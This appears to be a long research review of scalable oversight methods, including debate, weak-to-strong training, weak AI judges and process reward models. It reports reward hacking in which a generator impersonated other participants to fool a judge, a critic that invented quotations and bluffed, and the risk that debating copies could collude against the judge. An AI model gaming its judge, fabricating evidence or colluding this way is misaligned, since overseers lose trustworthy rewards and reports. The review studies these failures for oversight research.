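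Lang and colleagues conclude that one small model cannot make full use of a long argument and that the ensemble succeeds mainly because its debates are diverse. This is plausible, but another explanation fits the same results. Chance details of wording in any single transcript may push a weak model towards the right or the wrong answer, and averaging over four transcripts would cancel some of these effects. The strong model could then receive better labels even if none of the weak models had followed an argument.

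Averaging can help without debate. *EnsemW2S* (2025) improved weak-to-strong training by combining the outputs of several weak models token by token. *Debate or Vote* (2025) examined debates in which several models exchange answers without a judge, and found that majority voting accounts for most of the benefit. Voting alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%.

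*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theoretical results that appear to conflict, so theory does not settle whether debate helps. Hu and colleagues proved that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In a model by Choi and colleagues, debate among interchangeable participants leaves the expected share of correct answers unchanged from round to round, so any gain has to come from the vote.

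Consensus among debating models can even replace the weak supervisor. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes training models on the majority answer from a debate, with no judge reading it. On two sets of mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, or better, for nearly all the models and training methods tested.

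A researcher could separate these explanations by giving each of the four weak models a different background note written by the strong model, or a different one of its answers with no arguments attached. In the table's comparison, the four models that share one set of transcripts differ only in the random seed used in fine-tuning, so they are much alike. It would also help to know how accurate the weak models became with the transcripts, but Lang and colleagues report figures only for the strong model trained on the resulting labels.

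*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for linear learners that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how much a student gains from it, because the student filters out errors of a kind it cannot represent and inherits the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The proof does not cover the fine-tuning of a language model, but it shows why a better student is weak evidence of a better-informed supervisor. The transcripts might have made the weak models' errors more random, and so easier for the strong model to filter out, without making the weak models much more accurate.

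Longer debates did not help either. When Lang and colleagues extended the debates to as many as six turns on SciQ and AnthropicHH, accuracy fell steadily after the third turn. They attribute the drop to the debaters losing track of long transcripts and failing to follow instructions. The result is therefore a poor test of the readers, since even a careful reader would gain little from a muddled rebuttal.

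A weak model can also benefit from a transcript without following the argument. Because it trains on correct answers, it can learn to rely on any feature of the text that tends to accompany them. A copy of Qwen-14B that has to defend a false answer might write more vaguely or repeat itself, and the weak model could learn to detect this while ignoring the substance. Lang and colleagues' weak models produce only a score for each of the two options, so there is no written reasoning to examine for signs that they checked the arguments.

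In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. They tested five pairs of models and reviewed the judges' responses to see whether each verdict rested on the judge's own derivation. In three pairs, the judges nearly always did their own checking, and adding the critic improved their verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In the other two pairs, adding the critic did not improve the verdicts, and the judges checked less. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with only the proposer and in 31% with a critic as well. It tended to summarise the disagreement as testimony from the two models.

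In both unsuccessful pairs the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so the five pairs cannot show which of the two problems mattered more. They do show that a weak model can read a debate and return a correct verdict without checking what the debaters claim. Qwen-7B is older and less capable than gpt-oss-20B, so it is risky to assume that Qwen-7B did better. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing. On the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw only the opening statements or the full debate. These debaters were much stronger than Qwen-14B, so this result is harder to blame on debaters losing track of the argument.

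### Two designs from 2024

Lang and colleagues present their experiment as the first to show that a simple combination of scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training improves results on OpenAI's language tasks. Nearly a year earlier, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had tried debate on SciQ in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, and it made the labels worse.

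The weak supervisor was a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters and no training on the task. Two copies of a 7B model wrote opposing explanations, and each revised its own twice in response to the other's. The supervisor read the latest versions and answered yes or no. It labelled 67.6% of the examples correctly without debate, 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three. The strong model scored 82.6% when trained on the labels produced without debate and 82.2% when trained on those produced after three rounds.

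One failure shows how little the supervisor took from the arguments. The question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. When asked directly, the supervisor rejected this answer and explained that organic compounds are built from carbon. In the debate, one side defended hydrogen because it is abundant in living things, and the other pointed out that organic compounds contain carbon. The supervisor then accepted hydrogen, even though the debate included the decisive fact, which the supervisor had itself given when asked directly.

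Sang and colleagues suspect that the longer text and its opposing claims confused such a small model. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with objective answers. This is less convincing, because Lang and colleagues later obtained their largest improvement over plain training on the same dataset. Lang and colleagues used larger supervisors and trained them on debates with known outcomes.

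Having the 7B model write a short note of background knowledge was simpler than having it argue a side, and it worked better. The supervisor's accuracy rose to 74.9% and the strong model's to 84.8%. Combining the results of eleven such runs raised these to 76.8% and 85.1%. But a supervisor has to take a background note on trust. Debate is supposed to protect a reader from a misleading model, but neither Sang and colleagues nor Lang and colleagues tested it on a model that was trying to mislead, except by telling one debater to defend a wrong answer.

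The strong model in these experiments also benefited fairly little from what its supervisor had learned. When the labels became 7.3 points more accurate, the strong model improved by only 2.2 points. This fits the elicitation hypothesis, and it limits how much a better-informed supervisor can contribute.

Sang and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, a second stage without human supervisors. Once models far exceed human ability, the strongest aligned model would supervise the next one, and so on.

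Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, tested only part of what they proposed. In their design, a strong and a weak model each give a decision and an explanation, and a judge, possibly a person, scores how much better the strong model's explanation is than the weak model's. Training would push the strong model to agree with the weak model's decisions and to give good explanations. As printed, their formula minimises the judge's score, which would reward worse explanations, so a minus sign is presumably missing.

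They claim that the debate component improves transparency, but their experiments do not include it. They report results for the confidence loss, for training through a series of intermediate models, and for extra training on unlabelled text. Several headline figures, including the median PGR with and without the confidence loss, match those of Burns and colleagues, so it is unclear how much independent evidence the results add even for those methods. The paper is useful mainly as an early proposal to train the explanations themselves, which Lang and colleagues do not attempt.

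### What a person would receive

A debate can give an overseer a reason in ordinary language, which plain weak-to-strong training never does. Suppose the bank held a debate about the 400,000-line update. One copy of the model argues that the code is safe. Another replies that the permission check fails to run for account names longer than 64 characters, and the first insists that no such account could exist. The engineer can check which copy is right by trying to open an account with a 65-character name, and she would learn something about the program.

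She would have to read the debate first, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to. Lang and colleagues drew up to 20,000 examples from each dataset and used half of them to produce labels. With four debates per example, that is up to 40,000 transcripts per dataset, which would take one person more than 3,300 hours to read at five minutes each. The weak models read them instead and return only probabilities. If the four probabilities that the update is unsafe are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the label is their average, 0.65. Each of the four debates may have been about a different alleged fault, so there may be no single reason for the label.

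The engineer also can't learn from the arguments what the debaters would have concluded for themselves. One copy attacked the update because the researchers prompted it to, and it would have looked for faults in a perfect program too. Its argument may still be sound, and she can judge it on its merits, but she can't treat it as Qwen-14B's own assessment of the code. In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic decides for itself whether to agree, so its objection at least reflects its own verdict.

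The model that the bank would eventually use is further removed from the arguments. It learned from the update and the number 0.65, without any mention of account names. It might learn to reject similar programs because of the skipped check or because of the comments in the code, and either habit could fit the labels. When it judges a new update, it gives a verdict without a transcript. The bank could hold another debate about that update, but this would produce arguments for and against the verdict instead of an explanation of how the model reached it.

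The transcripts would still be worth keeping. If the trained model began to approve a certain kind of faulty program, the engineer could search the debates about similar programs to see whether a persuasive bad argument had led to wrong labels. She could also repair the permission check and see whether the model then accepted the update, which would test whether it had learned the reason that won the debate. Lang and colleagues measured how often the strong model was right, but did not run this kind of test.

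## Training a strong model against a critic and a weak judge

Lang and colleagues used debates to produce better labels, without training their strong model to win them. Developers can instead train the strong model to win, using reinforcement learning to reward it for favourable verdicts from a weaker model that judges each exchange. This tests the judge much harder than reading fixed transcripts does, because over many rounds the strong model can discover which bad arguments the judge accepts.

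Earlier evidence on whether debate helps a weak judge was mixed, and little of it involved training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones. When they assigned sides at random, judges did better on every task with a debate than with a single consultant arguing for one answer. Judges also did better with a debate than unaided when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone could see the same material.

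*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first debate training that made a judge more accurate, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading comprehension questions with two answer choices. Because the answers were assigned, this design can show whether training debaters helps a judge, but not whether it improves the answers they would choose themselves.

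### A game between two copies of one model

A team at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace human ratings. Its main weakness is reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. In 2023, Leike noted that no one had tested how a weakly supervised reward holds up under hard training. The DeepMind experiment comes close to that test, but it uses a weaker model as the direct source of reward.

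The strong model is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. Each round begins with a competition-style mathematics problem. One copy of the strong model, the generator, writes a solution ending in a final answer. Another copy, the critic, writes a critique of the solution. Each copy can reason privately first, but the other copy and the judge see only the text it presents.

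The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is *r*, the share of votes that the answer is correct, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. Apart from penalties for breaking the format or length rules, one reward rises only when the other falls. The generator and critic share one set of weights, which has to learn both roles.

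The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results of this training. They ran two other kinds of training for comparison. In one, the same judge rewarded the generator without a critic's input. In the other, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives an approximate ceiling on performance.

On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems. The strong model starts slightly below that but soon overtakes it, so the judge is weaker in potential rather than in initial accuracy.

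### The size of the gain

On held-out problems, the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when correct answers supplied the reward. The researchers compute the share of the gap that debate recovers as follows:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The DeepMind researchers calculate performance gap recovered (PGR) from the accuracy the strong model reaches when the weak judge rewards it without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues start from the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Measured from the judge's own 66.7%, the strong model recovers about 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one. The critic adds 2.1 percentage points of accuracy whichever baseline is used, but most of the 76% comes from training with the weak judge alone.

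The 45% is also rather uncertain. It combines three runs without a critic and four with one, but the ceiling comes from a single run. The share would fall to 37% if the ceiling were one point higher and rise to 57% if it were one point lower. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

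They think what happened after the peak matters more, and this seems right. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak through many more training steps. Developers cannot see the peak on a task where nobody has the correct answers, so they cannot choose to stop training there.

Some of this stability may come from slower training rather than from the critic. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The generator therefore learned more slowly, and may also have taken longer to learn to fool the judge. A run without a critic at the same reduced pace would help to separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

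### What happened to the judge

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the correct ones. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct solutions it approves and wrong solutions it rejects, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong solutions it approves and correct solutions it rejects, then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

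On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores about 0. MCC is useful because a judge that approves nearly everything can still have high accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge approves all 75 along with 23 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 77% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.25.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator learned to fill its solutions with confident assertions and with text written as if it came from another participant in the procedure. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, repeating the generator's steps and accepting unjustified claims. The judge's weights were fixed, so these changes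 came entirely from the solutions it was reading.

With a critic, the judge maintained its MCC for much longer and kept working through the solution and the objections step by step. The critic often pointed out steps that the generator had skipped. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, which occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. It rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because its reward depended only on votes against the generator.

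A model may generalise tricks that fool a judge more easily than it generalises mathematical skills. When the researchers repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but the gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. They say this may be because a judge's blind spots are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could do a lot of damage.

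### The price of a short critique

The good results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary experiments with no limit, the critic began writing much longer replies and soon won almost every round, because the judge tended to favour longer text, and accuracy then collapsed. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that ran over. They believe that without some such restriction, debate training would probably produce a critic that fools the judge by default.

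A word limit also restricts honest critics. The critic of the bank's 400,000-line update could explain in 150 words that the code skips a permission check for long account names, but it could not explain a fault that depends on how a dozen modules interact under heavy load. The limit may therefore hide the kind of flaw an overseer most needs help with.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with the less reassuring ones of a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their generator's answers improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. The DeepMind researchers stress that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, whereas their own had more to learn. But the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed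 the judge until the researchers limited how much it could write, so the two results may be more similar than they seem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also report misaligned incentives in a related debate game, even though they had carefully matched its rewards to the theory's assumptions.

The critic behaved worst when the judge was least able to check it. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Nearly all of the critic's valid objections were about copying errors.

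Letting the generator reply to the critique made this weakened judge more reliable. The judge again took mathematical details into account, and the generator's accuracy came close to its level with the standard judge and no reply. The replies were not carefully argued, and they used emphatic formatting and accusations against the critic. In preliminary experiments, adding a reply did not help the standard judge, perhaps because it was already performing adequately.

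In another experiment, the researchers prompted both players to mislead the weakened judge. The generator was supposed to give wrong answers to the math problems, and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The generator soon learned to ignore its prompt, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge believed some of them, but the generator's peak accuracy still roughly matched that of ordinary debate.

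This result suggests that debate can improve the answers a model learns to give without improving the judge's understanding of why they are right. The answers can improve even when the critic lies, provided that wrong answers still lose more often than correct ones. But someone reading the exchange to find out what was wrong with a solution would often come away with a false reason. The researchers call prompted misbehaviour a relatively mild test, and they have not yet tried the method on a model that has learned to deceive.

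Training a critic to lead a judge to the correct verdict proved difficult. The researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to the right verdict, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them. A strong model could therefore recognize that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince the judge.

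### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

The judge's behaviour in these experiments ranged from working carefully through the problem to believing almost everything it was told, and both can produce correct verdicts. Elasky and colleagues examined this difference more directly in experiments from May 2026. They did no training, and their critic does not always oppose the other model, since both models can succeed if the solution is correct and the critic says so.

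Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for each class is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of solutions the judge correctly places in the class, FP is the number it wrongly places there, and FN is the number of members it misses. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

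The table compares a full debate with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its own solution and no critic replies. Gains are in hundredths of macro-F1, with 95% intervals. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from the critic | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
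| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

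The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three successful pairs, but had essentially no advantage in the other two. Debate may still have a small effect in those two pairs, since the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about three to five points.

The judge's own ability to solve the problems does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone but benefited greatly from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of its programming problems and did not. This is encouraging for human oversight, because human judges will often be unable to solve the problems themselves.

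Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of all cases with consultancy and 8.3% with debate. The other two successful pairs showed similar drops, without a comparable rise in wrongly rejected solutions. Reducing wrong approvals matters more for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

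The gain depends on how weak the judge is without a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. It fell because the larger judge was much better without a debate, while its verdicts after a debate were no worse. Simplifying the original judge's instructions also cut the gain, to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate for that pair.

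Rebuttals added almost nothing in the successful pairs (for Qwen3.5-35B, macro-F1 was 0.833 with them and 0.846 without). They did sway the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changing 104 of its rejections to approvals and 28 of its approvals to rejections, but its error rate hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, in which a further turn helped a weakened judge, but the DeepMind critic had learned in training to attack everything, so the model it criticized had more to correct. Elasky and colleagues also do not claim that their finding applies to training.

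Two of their transcripts show the difference between verification and testimony. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its subtrees, or report that no such tree exists. The critic objected that the program's test for impossible totals was too lenient. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, but the program would try to build a tree for a total of three or four. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the argument, constructed a test case that neither debater had tried, and correctly rejected the program. The judge had approved the same program when it saw no critique.

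In the other transcript, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero, but it got the details wrong. The right output was 1, and the critic claimed that the program would print 0, when it actually prints 4. A judge who traced the code would have noticed this mistake and still rejected the program. Instead of tracing the code, gpt-oss-20B wrote a table of checks that wrongly listed zero as a special case the program handled, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

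A judge that verifies uses the critic to decide where to look. Once it has found the failing input, its verdict no longer depends on the critic's honesty or competence. A judge that defers needs to know how reliable the critic is, and in the DeepMind game the critic's reward made it object to nearly everything. In the terms used for the bank's engineer, only the judge that verifies has a reason it has checked, while the judge that defers may reach the same verdict knowing only what the critic told it.

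### Is the checking real?

The evidence that the successful judges verified anything is weaker than the percentages suggest. A single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, classified the judges' responses by type of behaviour, and no human checked its labels. The programming figures also rest on only 51 to 89 reviewed responses in each condition. Sampling error could not account for a fall from 82% to 31%, but a reviewer reading only text might well mistake plausible-looking working for actual verification.

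The accuracy figures also cannot show whether the judges understood the critic's opinion or merely copied it. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw that opinion ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges absorbed a useful signal, but a judge that merely copied the critic would also match its score.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later found some evidence that judges copy the critic, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post rewritten in June 2026. They compared judges' recall (the share of relevant cases a classifier identifies) when the critic was right and when it was wrong. When the critic was wrong, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for Qwen3.5-35B, the successful programming judge, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. They conclude that much of debate's benefit probably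 comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping".

This weakens the distinction between judges that verify and judges that defer, but doesn't eliminate it. Problems that mislead a critic tend to be hard, so even a judge that checks the critique would do worse on them. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may make the same mistakes. A cleaner test would attach deliberately false critiques to problems the judge normally does well on and measure how often the judge accepts them.

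Independent checking can also cause a judge to reach the wrong verdict. In one case, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, overruled them, claiming a bug that the code explicitly guards against. Its instructions told it to be sceptical and construct its own tests. Simplifying these instructions improved its verdicts when it had no critic, but made gpt-oss-20B's verdicts worse, so there may be no instruction about how hard to check that works well for judges in general.

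The post adds mathematics problems to the comparison, and the measured benefit of debate depends heavily on what the judge sees when there is no critic. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, accuracy was 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy, where the judge heard only a one-sided defence of the solution. The same judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, so the critic had mainly undone the harm of the one-sided defence. Qwen3.5-35B did benefit from debate, scoring 0.690 after a full debate and 0.641 with the solution alone. Qwen3-4B scored lower after a debate than with the solution alone.

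Elasky and colleagues call their account of when debate works a hypothesis, because it began with only five pairs of models and the successful pairs were also the most capable overall. A commenter under the post objected that a test of oversight ought to examine a contest between adversaries, but this procedure resembles an elaborate grading aid because the critic is free to agree. The researchers accept that their debates are not adversarial and say they want to study both adversarial and non-adversarial debates under training.

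### What remains after the training

The DeepMind team intends to keep only the generator's first answer after training. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that the critic exists to make the reward accurate, and that they mostly don't mind what it writes as long as the generator ends up correct and well behaved. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that it may lie.

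If the bank used a reviewer trained this way, the engineer would receive the reviewer's written case for its verdict but no critique. That is still more than she would get from plain weak-to-strong training. The generator is prompted to make its reasoning easy to follow for a judge who may be less capable, and training penalises it when the judge isn't convinced, so its explanation may well contain a reason she can check.

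However, the written solution may not faithfully reflect the generator's reasoning. The generator reasons before it writes, and the judge never sees this reasoning. The judge also votes on whether the final answer is correct, so a solution with a flawed argument can win if its answer is right. The researchers acknowledge that this would not show up in their accuracy figures.

The team expects current AI systems to supply the rewards for training their successors, partly because some tasks now run to millions of tokens, too long for people to judge quickly. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. That could give the auditors a good understanding of the method even if they read few of the answers, but the researchers themselves cannot yet fully explain why debate keeps the judge's performance stable or why accuracy stops improving before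 it reaches the ceiling.

The auditors would also have to establish that the two players were really opposed. Even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so the team wants to start debate training with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do so. Two copies of the same model would seem unusually able to cooperate, and a judge who accepts criticism without checking it could not tell when the critic had stopped trying.

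## Supervising the steps of reasoning

In the DeepMind experiment, a flawed argument could still win if its final answer was right. Process supervision is meant to address this by grading each step of the reasoning. It could also show a human overseer where the reasoning goes wrong, which a verdict on the whole solution does not.

Suppose a school is taking 84 pupils and 37 adults on a trip, in buses that seat 50, and a model has to work out how many buses it needs. The model writes:

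1. 84 + 37 = 111 people.
2. 111 ÷ 50 = 2.22.
3. The school cannot hire part of a bus, so it needs 3.

The model's answer of 3 buses is correct, but in step 1 it forgot to carry a ten and counted 111 people instead of 121. Outcome supervision grades only the final answer and marks the solution correct, while process supervision marks step 1 wrong. Rewarding the outcome would reinforce the habit of dropping the ten, which gives the right answer here only by luck. With 67 adults, the model would count 141 people and hire 3 buses, when the 151 people need 4.

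### Human labels for every step

An early comparison on grade-school mathematics found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar results. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. A model built on GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, since that model must have missed a mistake in each one.

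The researchers then trained a process reward model to predict the labels. It scores a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To test the model, they generated many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and had it pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

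The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, but the labels in that experiment came from the large reward model instead of people.

The labellers could locate mistakes because they understood the mathematics, and they also saw the correct final answers. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about supervising reasoning that people cannot follow. People also have to trust the judgements of the resulting reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such a model is itself opaque and can be gamed, and proposes replacing it with programmed checks where possible. *Step-Wise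 Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard training sets, which is a concern for schemes that train them on easy problems for use on hard ones.

### Noisy labels in place of experts

Having experts label hundreds of thousands of reasoning steps in biology would be prohibitively expensive. In *DC-W2S* (short for "dual-consensus weak-to-strong"), Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) instead trained a process reward model on cheap, unreliable labels. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a particular line of human cells affects the expression of another.

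A small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning about such questions. The researchers labelled every step in two ways. First, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the step was correct, using three different prompts. One gave background facts about the genes, one gave the same facts with worked examples, and one gave neither. Second, three other models each tried several times to complete the solution from that step, and each model's label depended on whether about half of its attempts reached the right answer. Each step's final label was the majority vote over all these labels.

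Both methods need the correct final answer, which the judge also sees. The completion method does not test whether a step is true. In the bus problem, nearly every continuation from "111 people" would end with 3 buses, so the method would label the false sum correct. The judge might notice the mistake, but its three votes would only tie with the other three.

To find out which labels to rely on, Chan and colleagues measure two kinds of agreement. With a label of 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", they are:

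Self-consensus = 1 − variance of the step's labels

Neighbourhood consensus = average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps

Self-consensus is 1 if all six labels agree, about 0.86 if they split five to one, and 0.75 if they split evenly. A program finds similar steps by comparing the meaning of their text. A refined version considers only steps about biologically similar genes, because similar sentences can concern unrelated biology. The two measures sort the steps into four groups.

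| Group | Labels for this step | Labels for similar steps | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Agree | Agree | The most useful group by itself |
| P2 | Agree | Conflict | Can help alongside P1, mainly in predicting the direction of a gene's response |
| P3 | Conflict | Agree | Poor by itself, but helps alongside P1 in predicting whether a gene responds in unfamiliar cells |
| P4 | Conflict | Conflict | Poor by itself, but sometimes helps alongside P1 |

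The researchers use the groups to choose a smaller set of chains in which all four groups are about equally common, since easy steps would otherwise dominate. They can also ignore the labels in some groups during training. Using only the P1 labels, about 62% of the total, barely reduced performance.

The reward model starts as a copy of Qwen3-4B and learns to predict the majority label for each step. "Weak" here describes the quality of the labels, since the model that judged the steps is eight times the size of the reward model. The experiment therefore does not show that a less capable supervisor can train a more capable model.

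In the main tests, a model generated eight chains of reasoning per question and the reward model picked the best. On a cell line absent from its training data, the average F1 score was 53.2% for a single answer, 55.6% for a majority vote and 64.0% with the reward model. Training on 100,000 selected chains worked about as well as training on all 351,000. Process reward models trained on Lightman and colleagues' mathematics labels scored only about 57.5%. Training on the selected chains gave slightly worse results than training on the full set when another model, rbio1, wrote the answers (at best 69.7%, against 70.6%). It gave slightly better results on an unfamiliar task about the effects of genetic variants. Selection therefore seems more dependable for saving labels than for improving accuracy.

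All of these figures are based on final answers. Chan and colleagues began with the danger that a model might invent a plausible biological pathway, guess the right answer and mislead researchers. A higher F1 score cannot show that the reward model prefers real pathways to invented ones, so biologists would have to read the reasoning chains it picks to find out.

Agreement among the labellers is a poor substitute for such a check. Three of the labels come from one model, and if the labellers share a false belief about a pathway, steps that repeat it will end up in P1, the most trusted group. Chan and colleagues prove a bound on how often the reward model mislabels steps, but the proof assumes that the estimated reliability of each label equals its chance of being right and that similar steps generally share the same true label. They say the method does not replace expert judgement.

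### Hints from a weaker model

A weak model can also intervene in a strong model's reasoning instead of grading it. In *Woodpecker Distillation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut off a strong model's solution partway through and had a weaker model insert a short hint. The strong model then continued, and a program checked its final answer. The researchers call a failure a "reasoning bug" if such a hint can lead the strong model to the right answer.

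They tried several hints at each point and kept the points where some hints succeeded and others failed. At each of these points, they compared how the successful and failed hints changed the strong model's predictions of the next words. They then trained the model, without showing it the hints, to shift its predictions towards those that followed successful hints.

Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 53.4% to 54.8%, about 25 problems out of 1,763. The largest gains, 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points, came from two exams with 30 problems each, so they amount to three and four more correct answers. Still, the weaker model averaged only 36.8%, which shows that a helper need not be good at solving the problems itself.

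The hints do little to locate faults. On problems that the strong model had initially failed, it found a correct answer within 16 fresh attempts 24.2% of the time without a hint and 26.2% with one, so most of these repairs came from trying again. Wang and colleagues' definition of a reasoning bug does not require anyone to identify the wrong step, and a hint can succeed by starting a new line of thought or by luck. An engineer reading the record would see where an interruption changed the outcome, but she might still have to find the mistake herself. She would learn even less from the trained model, because it produces no list of what it has learned to correct.

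### Writing for a weaker reader

Prover-verifier games train a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check, in the hope that people will be able to check them too. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this ease of checking legibility. Their experiments used grade-school mathematics problems and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a small verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

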